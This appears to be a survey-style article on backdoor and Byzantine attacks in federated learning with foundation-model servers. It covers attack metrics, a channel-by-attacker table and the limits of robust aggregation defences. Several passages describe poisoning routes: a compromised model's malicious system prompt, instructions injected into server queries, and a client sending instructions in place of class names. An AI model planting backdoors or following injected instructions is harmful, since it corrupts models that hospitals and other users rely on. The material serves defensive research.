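# Backdoor and Byzantine attacks on federated learning with foundation-model servers and domain-model clients

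## Federated learning, foundation models and the two kinds of attack

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner, or client, trains on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results. In the standard form, all clients train copies of the same model and send back the weights. In a newer arrangement, the server has a foundation model (a large model pre-trained on broad data, such as a language model or an image generator), and each client has a domain model, which is usually smaller and suited to the client's task. The server and clients then exchange other information besides weights, such as synthetic data and predictions.

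A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger; otherwise the model works normally. A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything, through malice or fault. Researchers developed most of the theory of both attacks for the standard form of federated learning, and much of it depends on the details of that form.

Some hospitals already train models this way. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a federation of 71 sites on six continents that used MRI scans from 6,314 patients to train a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain tumour. The training scans stayed at the hospitals.

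### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Suppose $K$ hospitals take part and hospital $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ labelled scans. Round $t$ then runs as follows.

1. The server sends its current weights $w_t$ to the hospitals. (McMahan and colleagues pick a random fraction of the clients each time. Assume for simplicity that all of them take part.)
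2. Each hospital starts from $w_t$ and makes one or more passes over its own scans. For every small batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ and takes a step of size $\eta$ downhill: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server.
4. The server averages them, in proportion to the amount of data behind each:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

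Three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 scans would therefore have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the new model. The method is designed so that the server never inspects a scan, which also means the server cannot check whether a hospital trained on good data, or trained at all.

Averaging weights only makes sense if the models start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average of two networks was a bad model when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Step 1 of each round provides these shared starting weights.

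The algorithm also has to handle non-IID data. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's data is a fair sample of the whole. Non-IID data comes from distributions that differ between clients, and real hospitals nearly always have it. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, which describes a two-institution federation for diagnosing a rare muscle disease, lists differences in imaging equipment, patient demographics and the mix of diagnoses. Such differences can slow training considerably. In one of McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition experiments, a network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data, but 229 when most clients held only two of the ten digits.

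Non-IID data also matters for security, because an honest hospital with unusual patients sends unusual weights. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* that such a client is sometimes hard to distinguish from an attacker.

### When the server holds a foundation model

In another example, a company runs a large general model for medical images and text. Three hospitals each have a small network, one for outlining brain tumours, one for classifying muscle biopsies and one for sorting chest X-rays. The hospitals would like their networks to learn from the large model, and the company would like its model to learn more about real patients.

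Kang, Fan and colleagues (2023) named this setting FTL-FM in *Grounding Foundation Models through Federated Transfer Learning* and listed the obstacles to simpler solutions. The hospitals lack the computing power to train the large model, and they cannot send their scans to the company without compromising privacy. If the company sends out the full model, it risks its ownership of the model. Federated averaging is not enough because the models differ in size and architecture, so their weight vectors have different lengths and the sum in step 4 is undefined.

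One way around this is distillation, which trains a student model to match the outputs of one or more teacher models. The teacher labels a set of examples, the transfer dataset, with its predictions, often as probabilities ("tumour 0.85, swelling 0.10, healthy 0.05"). The student then trains until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The two models must share the same set of possible answers but can have different architectures, so a foundation model can teach a small diagnostic network, or the other way round. The transfer dataset may be public or synthetic, and its origin matters a great deal for security.

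Adapters reduce the resources needed to change the foundation model itself. An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters added to, or selected from, a model whose other weights stay frozen. A hospital can train the adapter on its own data and send only the adapter. *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the straightforward version, in which all clients train one shared adapter and the server averages it as in federated averaging. Every client needs the same frozen model, so this version is closer to the standard form of federated learning than distillation is.

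LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an adapter that writes the change to a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ of size 4,096 × 8 and $A$ of size 8 × 4,096, the hospital trains and sends 65,536 numbers, roughly 0.4% as many.

Two things have changed for attackers and defenders. First, a client no longer has to send a weight vector that the server can compare with those from other clients. Second, the foundation model has a long history outside the federation, and it brings any problems introduced there with it. McMahan and colleagues noted that clients have to place some trust in the server. If the server holds a foundation model, clients also have to trust its pre-training.

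Kang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their November 2023 survey. They expected servers and clients to interact in more varied ways than in ordinary federated learning, giving attackers more openings for "backdoors and Byzantine attacks". They also wrote that the security vulnerabilities of the setting "have been overlooked". The coverage in surveys of foundation models in federated learning partly supports that claim. In the 2026 version of their own survey, Li and colleagues compare eleven earlier ones and credit only three with full coverage of trustworthiness, a category that also includes privacy and intellectual property. Research on backdoors in ordinary federated learning, by contrast, now has a standard benchmark suite, *BackFed* (2025).

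### Backdoors

A backdoor has two parts, a trigger and a target output. In the brain-tumour model the trigger could be a small bright square in the corner of the scan, and the target output could be "no tumour".

Two numbers describe how well the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y^*$ for the target output. For a set $D$ of test inputs,

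$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } D \text{ with } f(T(x)) = y^*}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } D}$$

$D$ is best limited to inputs whose correct answer is not $y^*$, since an output of "no tumour" on a healthy scan is not a success for the attacker. Suppose the model classifies 940 of 1,000 ordinary scans correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. Testers then add the bright square to 200 scans that do show a tumour, and the model outputs "no tumour" on 190 of them, so the attack success rate is 95%. Without the square, the model misses the tumour on 12 of the same 200 scans, or 6%, which shows that the square causes the increase.

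*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes pixel-pattern backdoors, which require the attacker to alter the image, from semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a feature of an unaltered input. Its examples include a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and a keyboard model that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. In a hospital, a semantic backdoor might respond to the look of scans from one make of scanner, so the attacker would not have to alter any scans after training.

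Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested such attacks on federated averaging, with an image classifier and a word predictor. One malicious participant, selected in a single round, could bring the joint model to 100% backdoor accuracy (their name for attack success rate). In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants achieved 50% backdoor accuracy. Attackers who could tamper only with training data, not with the weights they sent, needed 400 for the same result. These figures are for clients that send full weight updates to a shared model, and new experiments would be needed to tell whether they apply to distillation or adapters.

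### Byzantine clients

"Byzantine" comes from the theory of distributed computing, where it describes the worst kind of failure. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, define it as completely arbitrary behaviour by some of the machines. They give stalled processes and biased data samples as practical causes, so a Byzantine client need not be malicious. For their proofs, however, they assume that Byzantine clients know what everyone else sends and how the server combines it, and may collude. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also counts sending nothing as Byzantine behaviour.

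One such client is enough to defeat plain averaging, and the proof takes a line of algebra. Go back to the three hospitals with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The smallest one wants the new model to have some weights $U$ of its own choosing. It sends

$$10\,U - 6\,w^1 - 3\,w^2$$

where $w^1$ and $w^2$ are the weights from the other two hospitals. The server multiplies this by 0.1 and adds $0.6\,w^1 + 0.3\,w^2$. Everything cancels except $U$. Blanchard and colleagues prove the result for any linear combination in which each client has a non-zero share. They state it for gradients rather than finished weights, but the arithmetic is the same. McMahan and colleagues had set clients that "send corrupted updates" aside as beyond the scope of their work, and later researchers proposed robust aggregation, meaning rules that limit the influence of a minority of bad messages.

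Some papers use "Byzantine" more narrowly. *Power to the Clients* (2025) describes Byzantine clients as deviating arbitrarily from the protocol, typically to degrade the model or keep it from converging. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues at one point reserve "Byzantine attack" for the crudest case, in which clients send random updates or train on randomly altered data. The broad sense is more useful to a defender, who sees a strange message but cannot know the motive behind it.

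### Where the two overlap

A backdoor is a property of a model, and "Byzantine" describes a client, so an incident can involve either, both or neither. Some cases are still hard to classify.

Take a faulty client without intent. In the glioblastoma federation one hospital, Site 48, had wrong annotations in its data. Pati and colleagues could correct such errors during training only if they were bad enough to move the global validation score. They found subtler ones afterwards, by looking for sites where the finished model scored unusually low. Site 48 presumably ran the training software as instructed, so under a definition that requires a departure from the protocol it was not Byzantine. Under the broad definition it was, if only mildly. Either way there was no backdoor, because nobody had tied a trigger to a target output. (Free-riders are a neighbouring case. They send made-up updates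 to collect a reward for taking part, which is deliberate, though damage is not the aim.)

A hospital can also be the source of a backdoor without knowing that its data is bad. Suppose it adds a collection of public scans to its training set, and someone outside the federation has put the bright square on a few hundred tumour scans in that collection and labelled them healthy. The hospital trains honestly, but the weights it sends carry a backdoor. The server receives the same kind of weights as it would from a hospital that planted the backdoor on purpose, so a defence against Byzantine clients has to deal with this case too. Checking the hospital's staff or software would not reveal the problem. A foundation-model server that hands out synthetic training data could, in principle, put every hospital in this position at once.

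A Byzantine client can send any update, including a carefully built backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues contrast the two attacks by their goals. The Byzantine attacker wants to prevent convergence, while the backdoor attacker wants a joint model that converges and works well except when the trigger is present. This is a fair description of typical goals, but the attacks can overlap. Their own attacker controls the local data, training procedure and final weights of its clients, and can change tactics from round to round. They also point out that Byzantine-tolerant methods aim to guarantee convergence, which a model can achieve even with a backdoor inside it.

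### Why clean accuracy is not enough

Testing a model on ordinary data before using it fails to detect backdoors almost by definition. If two models give the same answer on every input without the trigger, they have the same clean accuracy on a test set that contains no triggers, but one may have an attack success rate of 0% and the other 100%.

A semantic trigger can appear in a test set by chance, but if the trigger is rare, testing will probably still miss the backdoor. If one scan in 10,000 has the feature, a test set of 1,000 scans has about a one-in-ten chance of containing an example, and a single wrong diagnosis looks like an ordinary mistake. The hospital also can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. Researchers can report it because they planted the backdoor themselves.

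Clean accuracy also measures only one set of weights at one moment. A federation may score 94% after round 50 even though it includes a Byzantine client that has sent flawless updates in every round so far and will send $10\,U - 6\,w^1 - 3\,w^2$ in round 51. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that federated models keep receiving updates throughout their deployment, so a malicious participant always has another chance to be selected.

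A further gap is that no single accuracy figure covers the federation when each hospital keeps its own domain model. This is an inference from the arrangement, not an experimental result. A good score for one hospital's chest X-ray model is weak evidence that another's brain-tumour model works, even if both learned from the same server, and an average over all hospitals can hide one that is doing badly. Something similar happened at Site 48, where the global score stayed good and only the site's own curve looked wrong.

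## What servers and clients exchange, and who can corrupt it

In federated averaging, the server and the clients send each other weights and nothing else. When the server holds a foundation model, the messages depend on whose model the federation wants to improve. Kang and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- The foundation model improves the domain models. The company's large medical model helps the hospitals' small networks.
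- The domain models improve the foundation model. What the hospitals know about real patients goes into the company's model.
- Each improves the other, possibly over many rounds.

The three have nearly the same mathematical form. Write $F$ for the foundation model's weights, $W_k$ for client $k$'s domain model, $\ell_k$ for the loss on that client's private data and $p_k$ for the client's share. Leaving out the server's own training loss, each setting minimises

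$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\ell_k(F, W_k) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much private information leaks and $\eta$ sets how much the leakage counts. The settings differ in what the minimisation is over: the domain models $W_1,\dots,W_K$, the foundation model $F$, or all of them. The formula has a penalty for leaks but none for backdoors.

Kang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found that most work used the foundation model to improve the domain models. They found little work that used domain models to improve the foundation model, and even less in which the two improve each other, as in FedCoLLM and CrossLM.

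Many papers on "federated foundation models" study a different setting, in which the clients hold the foundation models and the server has no model and only aggregates. In FedIT, for example, clients fine-tune a language model on their own instructions and the server averages their LoRA adapters. Kang and colleagues treat this as a special case of joint training that reduces to ordinary federated learning. An attack on FedIT is good evidence about malicious client adapters, but it provides little evidence about a server whose own model generates data for everyone.

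### What the messages contain

*GPT-FL* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses foundation models only at the start. Clients send the names of their classes, such as "airplane". The server uses a language model to expand each name into a fuller description and an image generator to turn the descriptions into pictures. It then trains a small network on the pictures and sends the network, but not the pictures, to the clients, who use it as the starting point for ordinary federated learning.

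With very uneven client data, GPT-FL reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, while federated averaging reached 71%. On a set of flower photographs, GPT-FL reached 71% and federated averaging reached 30%.

Other systems send the synthetic data itself. In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and Wang (2023) use FedMD with a public dataset generated by a foundation model. Each client trains on this dataset and then on its private data. Clients then send the server their predictions on the public examples, the server averages these predictions, and each client trains to match the average. The clients' models can all have different architectures.

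In two more systems, clients and servers exchange the values a model computes for an example. FedGKT, from *Group Knowledge Transfer* (2020), has small networks on the clients and a large one on the server. The clients send representations (the numbers that an intermediate layer outputs for an input) and logits (the raw score for each class, before conversion to probabilities). The server trains on these and returns its own logits.

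In CreamFL, from *Multimodal Federated Learning via Contrastive Representation Ensemble* (2023), the server and clients exchange only representations of a public dataset of images and text. According to *Toward Enhancing Representation Learning in Federated Multi-Task Settings* (2026), the server scores each client's representation of an image by how well it matches the server's representation of the corresponding text, and scores text representations against its own image representations in the same way.

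Neither FedGKT nor CreamFL is a clear example of a foundation-model server. FedGKT's server model was ResNet-110, an image network, though Kang and colleagues argue that a foundation model could replace it. They count CreamFL's BERT text model as a foundation model, but *Toward Enhancing Representation Learning in Federated Multi-Task Settings* describes a CreamFL set-up that trains all its models from scratch.

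Split learning divides a single model between the parties. In FedBERT, each client holds the first and last layers and the server holds the middle. The client sends its activations (the outputs of its first layers) to the server, which runs the middle layers and sends the result back for the client to finish. Gradients then travel the same route in reverse. The client still needs the server for every prediction after training, so a dishonest server could change predictions by altering the results it sends back, without needing a backdoor.

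Finally, clients can leave the foundation model unchanged and learn how to query it. In Fed-BBPT, each client trains a small prompt generator by sending inputs and prompts to the foundation model and using the predictions it returns. A second server averages the clients' prompt generators. The two servers may belong to different organisations, which would add another party to trust.

### How offsite tuning works

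Suppose the company wants a hospital to improve the company's model, but it won't release the model and the hospital won't release its scans. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) proposed a way to do this in *Offsite-Tuning*, using a deliberately degraded copy of most of the model.

1. The company takes a few layers from the beginning and end of its model as the adapter, $A_1$ and $A_2$. It freezes the middle, $E$, so the full model is $A_2 \circ E \circ A_1$, with the input passing through $A_1$ first.
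2. It compresses $E$ into a smaller emulator, $E^*$, by dropping layers at regular intervals. If $E$ has 31 layers and the company keeps 16, the emulator consists of every second layer, including the first and last. If the company has the computing power, it also trains the emulator to imitate $E$'s outputs.
3. The hospital receives $A_2 \circ E^* \circ A_1$ and trains only $A_1$ and $A_2$ on its own data. The emulator is there to supply approximately the right gradients.
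4. The hospital returns the trained adapter, $A_1'$ and $A_2'$, and the company plugs it into the original: $A_2' \circ E \circ A_1'$.

The emulator must be good enough to train an adapter with, but not good enough to use in place of the full model. Xiao and colleagues tested this with GPT2-XL, a language model, on several sets of questions. On OpenBookQA, the full model scored 23.0% without tuning and 30.0% when fine-tuned directly. The emulator with a tuned adapter scored 24.0%, and the full model with the same adapter scored 28.2%.

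It did not always work this well. On WebQuestions, the plugged-in adapter reached 19.9%, compared with 26.4% for direct fine-tuning. On SciQ, the emulator scored 92.7% and the full model 93.2%, so a client could have kept the emulator with almost no loss in performance.

The original method has one data owner. FedOST extends it to many clients. The server combines their adapters under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum. FedOST still aims to protect privacy and ownership, and *GradOT* (2025), a later paper on compressing the emulator, frames the problem the same way.

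The hospital never sees the model its adapter will run in. An honest hospital can only pick the adapter that works best with the emulator. A malicious one is limited in the same way, because its backdoor has to survive the move from $E^*$ to $E$. I would not count on this as a defence, because ordinary skills survived the move fairly well in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, and a backdoor may too. This is only an inference, since their experiments had no attacker.

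### Four attackers

A malicious server can send anything to clients, and can send different things to different clients. A server could already distribute a bad model in federated averaging, but Li, Wu and Wang note that earlier work on federated backdoors concentrated on clients because the server only aggregated their updates. A server with a foundation model has legitimate reasons to send content of its own, which gives it more places to hide a backdoor.

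The company running an honest server may have a compromised foundation model and not know it. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) assumes that the server gets a language model from an open source, and that an attacker has already given the model a malicious system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every query). When the company asks for labelled tumour scans, some come back with a bright square in the corner and the label "healthy".

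An outsider can also tamper with the queries that the server sends to a foundation model. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) assumes an attacker who inserts instructions and a few poisoned examples into these queries. The attacker does this once, never joins the training and needs no access to the model's parameters or the clients' data. The clients then train on clean private data, so their updates show few anomalies. Attacks of this sort through synthetic data have worked in experiments.

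The outsider and the compromised model differ less than they seem to, because in both threat models the attack works through text in front of the query and leaves the foundation model's weights unchanged. Li, Wu and Wang's 2023 paper also assumes an open-source model, but its experiments generated data with GPT-4 and DALL-E, which are not open-source. The distinction is still useful to a defender, since checking a downloaded model is a different task from securing the path to an API.

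A malicious client is the same as a Byzantine client in ordinary federated learning, except that it sends different messages. If it sends an adapter that goes into the foundation model, the damage can reach the company's other customers, who never joined the federation.

A client may also be able to carry out the outsider's attack. GPT-FL puts clients' class names into a language-model query, so a client could send a sentence of instructions where the server expects a class name such as "airplane". GPT-FL's optional encoding, which shows the server the combined list of names without revealing who sent which, would make the attacker harder to identify. This is an inference from GPT-FL's design, without experimental evidence.

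The table combines the channels and attackers, with "outsider" meaning someone who tampers with the server's queries. The entries on corruption and harm follow mostly from who writes each message and who trains on it, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Channel | Direction | Who can corrupt it | Whose model is harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Server to clients | Malicious server, compromised foundation model, outsider | Domain models | FedMD with generated data |
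| Released or distilled model | Server to clients | Malicious server, compromised foundation model, outsider | Domain models | GPT-FL |
| Prompts | Clients to server; predictions and shared prompt generators return | Malicious client, either server, compromised foundation model | Clients' prompt generators | Fed-BBPT |
| Emulator with adapter | Emulator and adapter to client; tuned adapter returns | Malicious client, malicious server | Foundation model | Offsite-Tuning |
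| LoRA updates | Both ways | Malicious client, malicious server | Every model that uses the shared adapter | FedIT (server only aggregates) |
| Representations | Both ways | Malicious client, malicious server, compromised foundation model | Foundation model and domain models | CreamFL |
| Predictions | Both ways | Malicious client, malicious server, compromised foundation model | Server's model and domain models | FedGKT (also sends representations) |
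| Activations and gradients | Both ways | Malicious client, malicious server, compromised foundation model | The divided model | FedBERT |

### Does more variety give attackers more opportunities?

Kang and colleagues expect that it does. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. There are more kinds of message.
2. Each kind can carry an attacker's influence.
3. Existing defences guard only one kind, the client's weight update.

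The table shows that Premise 1 is true of the field as a whole, but an attacker faces a single system, which may use fewer kinds of message than the table lists. GPT-FL sends everything that federated averaging sends, plus class names and a pre-trained starting model. CreamFL exchanges representations instead of weights.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, because there would be no point in sending a message that had no effect on the receiver's model. Channels differ in how much an attacker can do with a message, and for several of them this was unknown when Kang and colleagues wrote. They thought clients could plant backdoors through offsite-tuning adapters and CreamFL representations, but found that researchers had rarely explored either.

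Premise 3 is too strong, but there is a real gap. The defences that Li, Wu and Wang list in 2024, such as limiting the size of updates and searching for anomalous ones, mostly target clients, so they help little when every client is honest and the bad data came from the server. But Kang and colleagues' own survey includes defences for people who receive a backdoored model. One of them, masking-differential prompting, hides different parts of an input and flags the input if the model's representation of it changes unusually much. *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (2024) claims to offer the first data-free defence against backdoors that come from the server. A server can also at least try the client-focused defences on adapters and LoRA updates, since these are still lists of numbers.

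Secure aggregation protects clients' privacy by hiding their individual updates, which also prevents the server from inspecting a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues present GPT-FL's compatibility with secure aggregation as an advantage. They also suggest that distillation methods are vulnerable to backdoors because they lack this compatibility, which seems doubtful to me given that secure aggregation hides malicious updates.

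Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for every system. The main counterexample is a system that replaces a wide channel with a narrow one.

Go back to the three hospitals with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When they sent weights, the smallest could set the new model to anything it wanted by sending large enough numbers. Suppose they now send probabilities for 5,000 public scans and three possible diagnoses. That is 15,000 numbers, while even a modest image network such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. More importantly, each number has to be between 0 and 1. If the honest hospitals both give a scan a 0.9 probability of showing a tumour and the dishonest one says 0, the average is

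$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.81$$

The dishonest hospital can move any average by at most 0.1. It might change the answer on borderline scans, but it can't control the whole model.

The attacker's influence is limited mainly because the values sent have a limited range. FedMD, as Li, Wu and Wang describe it, averages logits, which can be any size. If the honest hospitals send a tumour logit of 4 and the dishonest one sends −100, the weighted average is −6.4 and the attacker again determines the result for that scan. To keep the benefit of a narrow channel, the server has to reject or clip such values.

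Small messages can also be unsafe. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that prompt tuning can need about a thousand times less communication than full fine-tuning, but those few parameters affect every query that uses them. In offsite tuning, a client can't change the middle layers of the foundation model, but its adapter processes everything that goes into and comes out of them.

Restricting what clients can send also does not protect against attacks from the server. The hospitals need a transfer dataset to exchange predictions. If they use public scans from a source they trust, a malicious client has less reach than in federated averaging, and the foundation model adds no new route for attack. If the company's model generates the scans, all three server-side attackers have a route to every hospital. GPT-FL has more openings than either arrangement, because malicious clients can still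 send the same weight updates as in federated averaging and a backdoor can also arrive with the starting model.

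## What the classical defences assume

Most defences against bad clients in federated averaging change only the step where the server combines the clients' messages. Suppose five hospitals train a shared model and propose these changes to one of its weights: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10. The mean is 2.8, nearly three times the average of the first four. Most of the defences below limit how much the 10 affects the result.

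Client $i$ sends the update $g_i$. There are $n$ clients, of which $f$ are Byzantine, and the model has $d$ weights.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat every weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight $k$:

$$g[k] = \mathrm{med}\{g_1[k], \dots, g_n[k]\}$$

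The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

$$g[k] = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

In the example the median is 1.0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 10 and averages the other three values, which gives 1.03.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends a huge vector, which drags the average of all updates far away, and the other sends exactly that average. The average always minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks the second attacker's update. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates:

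1. For each update $g_i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them, $s(i) = \sum_{j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

With five hospitals and $f = 1$, each score covers two neighbours. The hospitals that sent 1.0 score 0.01, those that sent 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the one that sent 10 scores 160.21. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

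Krum needs $2f + 2 < n$. The proof also needs the honest updates to be independent draws from the same distribution, with

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and $g$, and $\eta$ depends on the number of clients. For five clients, one of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 4.2, so the typical distance must be less than about 24% of the gradient's length. Larger batches make this condition easier to meet, but it becomes harder to meet late in training because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best weights.

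The median also needs more than an honest majority, because it can fail when the honest gradients are too spread out relative to their mean. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients (−0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) and two Byzantine ones (−4 and −2). The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

### Clipping and noise

The server can also leave the average in place and limit the length of each update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, replace each update with

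$$\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i \rVert / M)}$$

where $M$ is the maximum length, and then add Gaussian noise to blur whatever remains of a backdoor. With $M = 2$, the 10 becomes 2 and the mean falls from 2.8 to 1.2. The attacker still has some influence, but a limited amount.

One test of limiting the length of client updates used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One attacker in every round tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped most of the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose, though adding a little noise helped.

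Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found a much worse trade-off, in which limits and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so honest training worked against the backdoor, which may explain part of the difference. Honest hospitals have no scans with a bright square in the corner, so their training would not correct that backdoor.

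### Filters that look for clusters

FLAME combines clipping and noise with a filter. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, measure the angle between two clients' models $w_i$ and $w_j$ by their cosine distance:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

The server groups models that point in similar directions, keeps the majority group, clips models with large norms and adds noise. The clustering algorithm determines the number of groups. If that number were fixed, an attacker could plant as many different backdoors as there are groups, and at least one would probably be grouped with the honest models.

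Nguyen and colleagues use the filter to remove the models with the strongest backdoors, so that the server needs to add less noise to counter the others. They don't claim that the filter finds every backdoored model. An attacker controls both the direction and the length of its model and can make the model arbitrarily hard to detect.

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces SignGuard, which instead examines the signs of the values in each update. Xu and colleagues designed it after studying the "Little is Enough" attack, in which the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each weight and send $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$, with a small $z$. If the mean is 0.1, the standard deviation 0.4 and $z$ is 0.3, they send −0.02, which is well inside the honest range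 but has the opposite sign to the mean. Xu and colleagues prove that such an update can be closer to the true average than some honest updates, so Krum may select it.

SignGuard therefore looks at signs as well as lengths:

1. The server compares the length of each update with the median length and removes the outliers, with a stricter limit for long updates than for short ones.
2. It calculates the share of positive, negative and zero entries in each update.
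3. It clusters the updates by these shares and trusts the largest cluster.
4. It combines the updates that pass both tests.

### Trusted data and pruning

FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset. The server trains on it to get its own update $g_0$, and gives each client the weight

$$t_i = \max(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

A client whose update points away from the server's has no influence.

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) uses server data more directly. The server tries out each client's gradient and gives the client more weight the further the loss falls on the server's own data. The method needs only one honest client, whereas Krum and the median need an honest majority.

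This works only if the server's data is good. Molodtsov and colleagues consider a small public or synthetic dataset a practical choice. If a compromised foundation model generated that dataset, the server would evaluate every client on poisoned examples, and might even give more weight to a client that shared the backdoor. Their experiments don't cover this case.

Neuron pruning leaves aggregation alone and changes the model afterwards. Sun and colleagues mention the conjecture behind it, that backdoors use a network's spare capacity. The defender runs a clean dataset $D$ through the model and records the average activation of each neuron $j$:

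$$a_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} h_j(x)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$. The defender removes the neurons with the lowest average outputs, one at a time, and stops when clean accuracy begins to drop. This works if the backdoor depends on neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. A backdoor can survive if it uses neurons that the model also needs for ordinary tasks.

### The five assumptions

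Taken together, these defences rely on five assumptions:

1. The server and its data are clean.
2. Most clients are honest.
3. Honest updates lie close together.
4. All updates lie in one vector space and combine linearly.
5. The server sees each update.

| Defence | Clean server | Honest majority | Honest updates close together | One vector space | Server sees each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
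| Median, trimmed mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Krum | Yes | Yes, $2f+2<n$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping with noise | Yes | No, but works best with few attackers | Similar lengths | Yes | Yes, or a proof of length |
| FLAME | Yes | Yes | Similar directions | Yes | Yes, or secure computation |
| SignGuard | Yes | Yes | Similar lengths and signs | Yes | Yes |
| FLTrust | Yes, and clean data | No | Close to the server's own update | Yes | Yes |
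| Pruning | Clean data and an honest pruner | No | No | No | No |

The assumption of a clean server matters most here because every defence that changes aggregation relies on it. Nguyen et al. and Xu et al. explicitly rule out attackers who control the server. Rodríguez-Barroso et al. describe a federation's coordinator as a trusted authority. Blanchard et al. also assume a reliable server and suggest running several copies of it in case one fails. Copies would not help against a compromised foundation model, since each copy would hold the same model.

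Go back to the five hospitals and suppose that all of them are honest. Normally their finished values for the weight would be 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. This time the server has sent out a starting model distilled from a compromised foundation model, in which the weight is 0.5 too high. The hospitals return 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5, and the median is 1.5. In general, for any shift $c$,

$$\mathrm{med}\{g_1 + c, \dots, g_n + c\} = \mathrm{med}\{g_1, \dots, g_n\} + c$$

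The trimmed mean and Krum also keep the shift, because the shift changes neither the order of the values nor the distances between them. If the hospitals send only their changes to the weight, the server receives nothing unusual and adds a normal change to a model that is already wrong.

This calculation assumes that honest training doesn't undo the shift. That is plausible for a backdoor, since training on clean scans does little to penalise the model's response to a trigger. Poisoned synthetic data creates the same difficulty, since the clients' updates show few anomalies in the outsider attack that Li, Wu and Wang describe.

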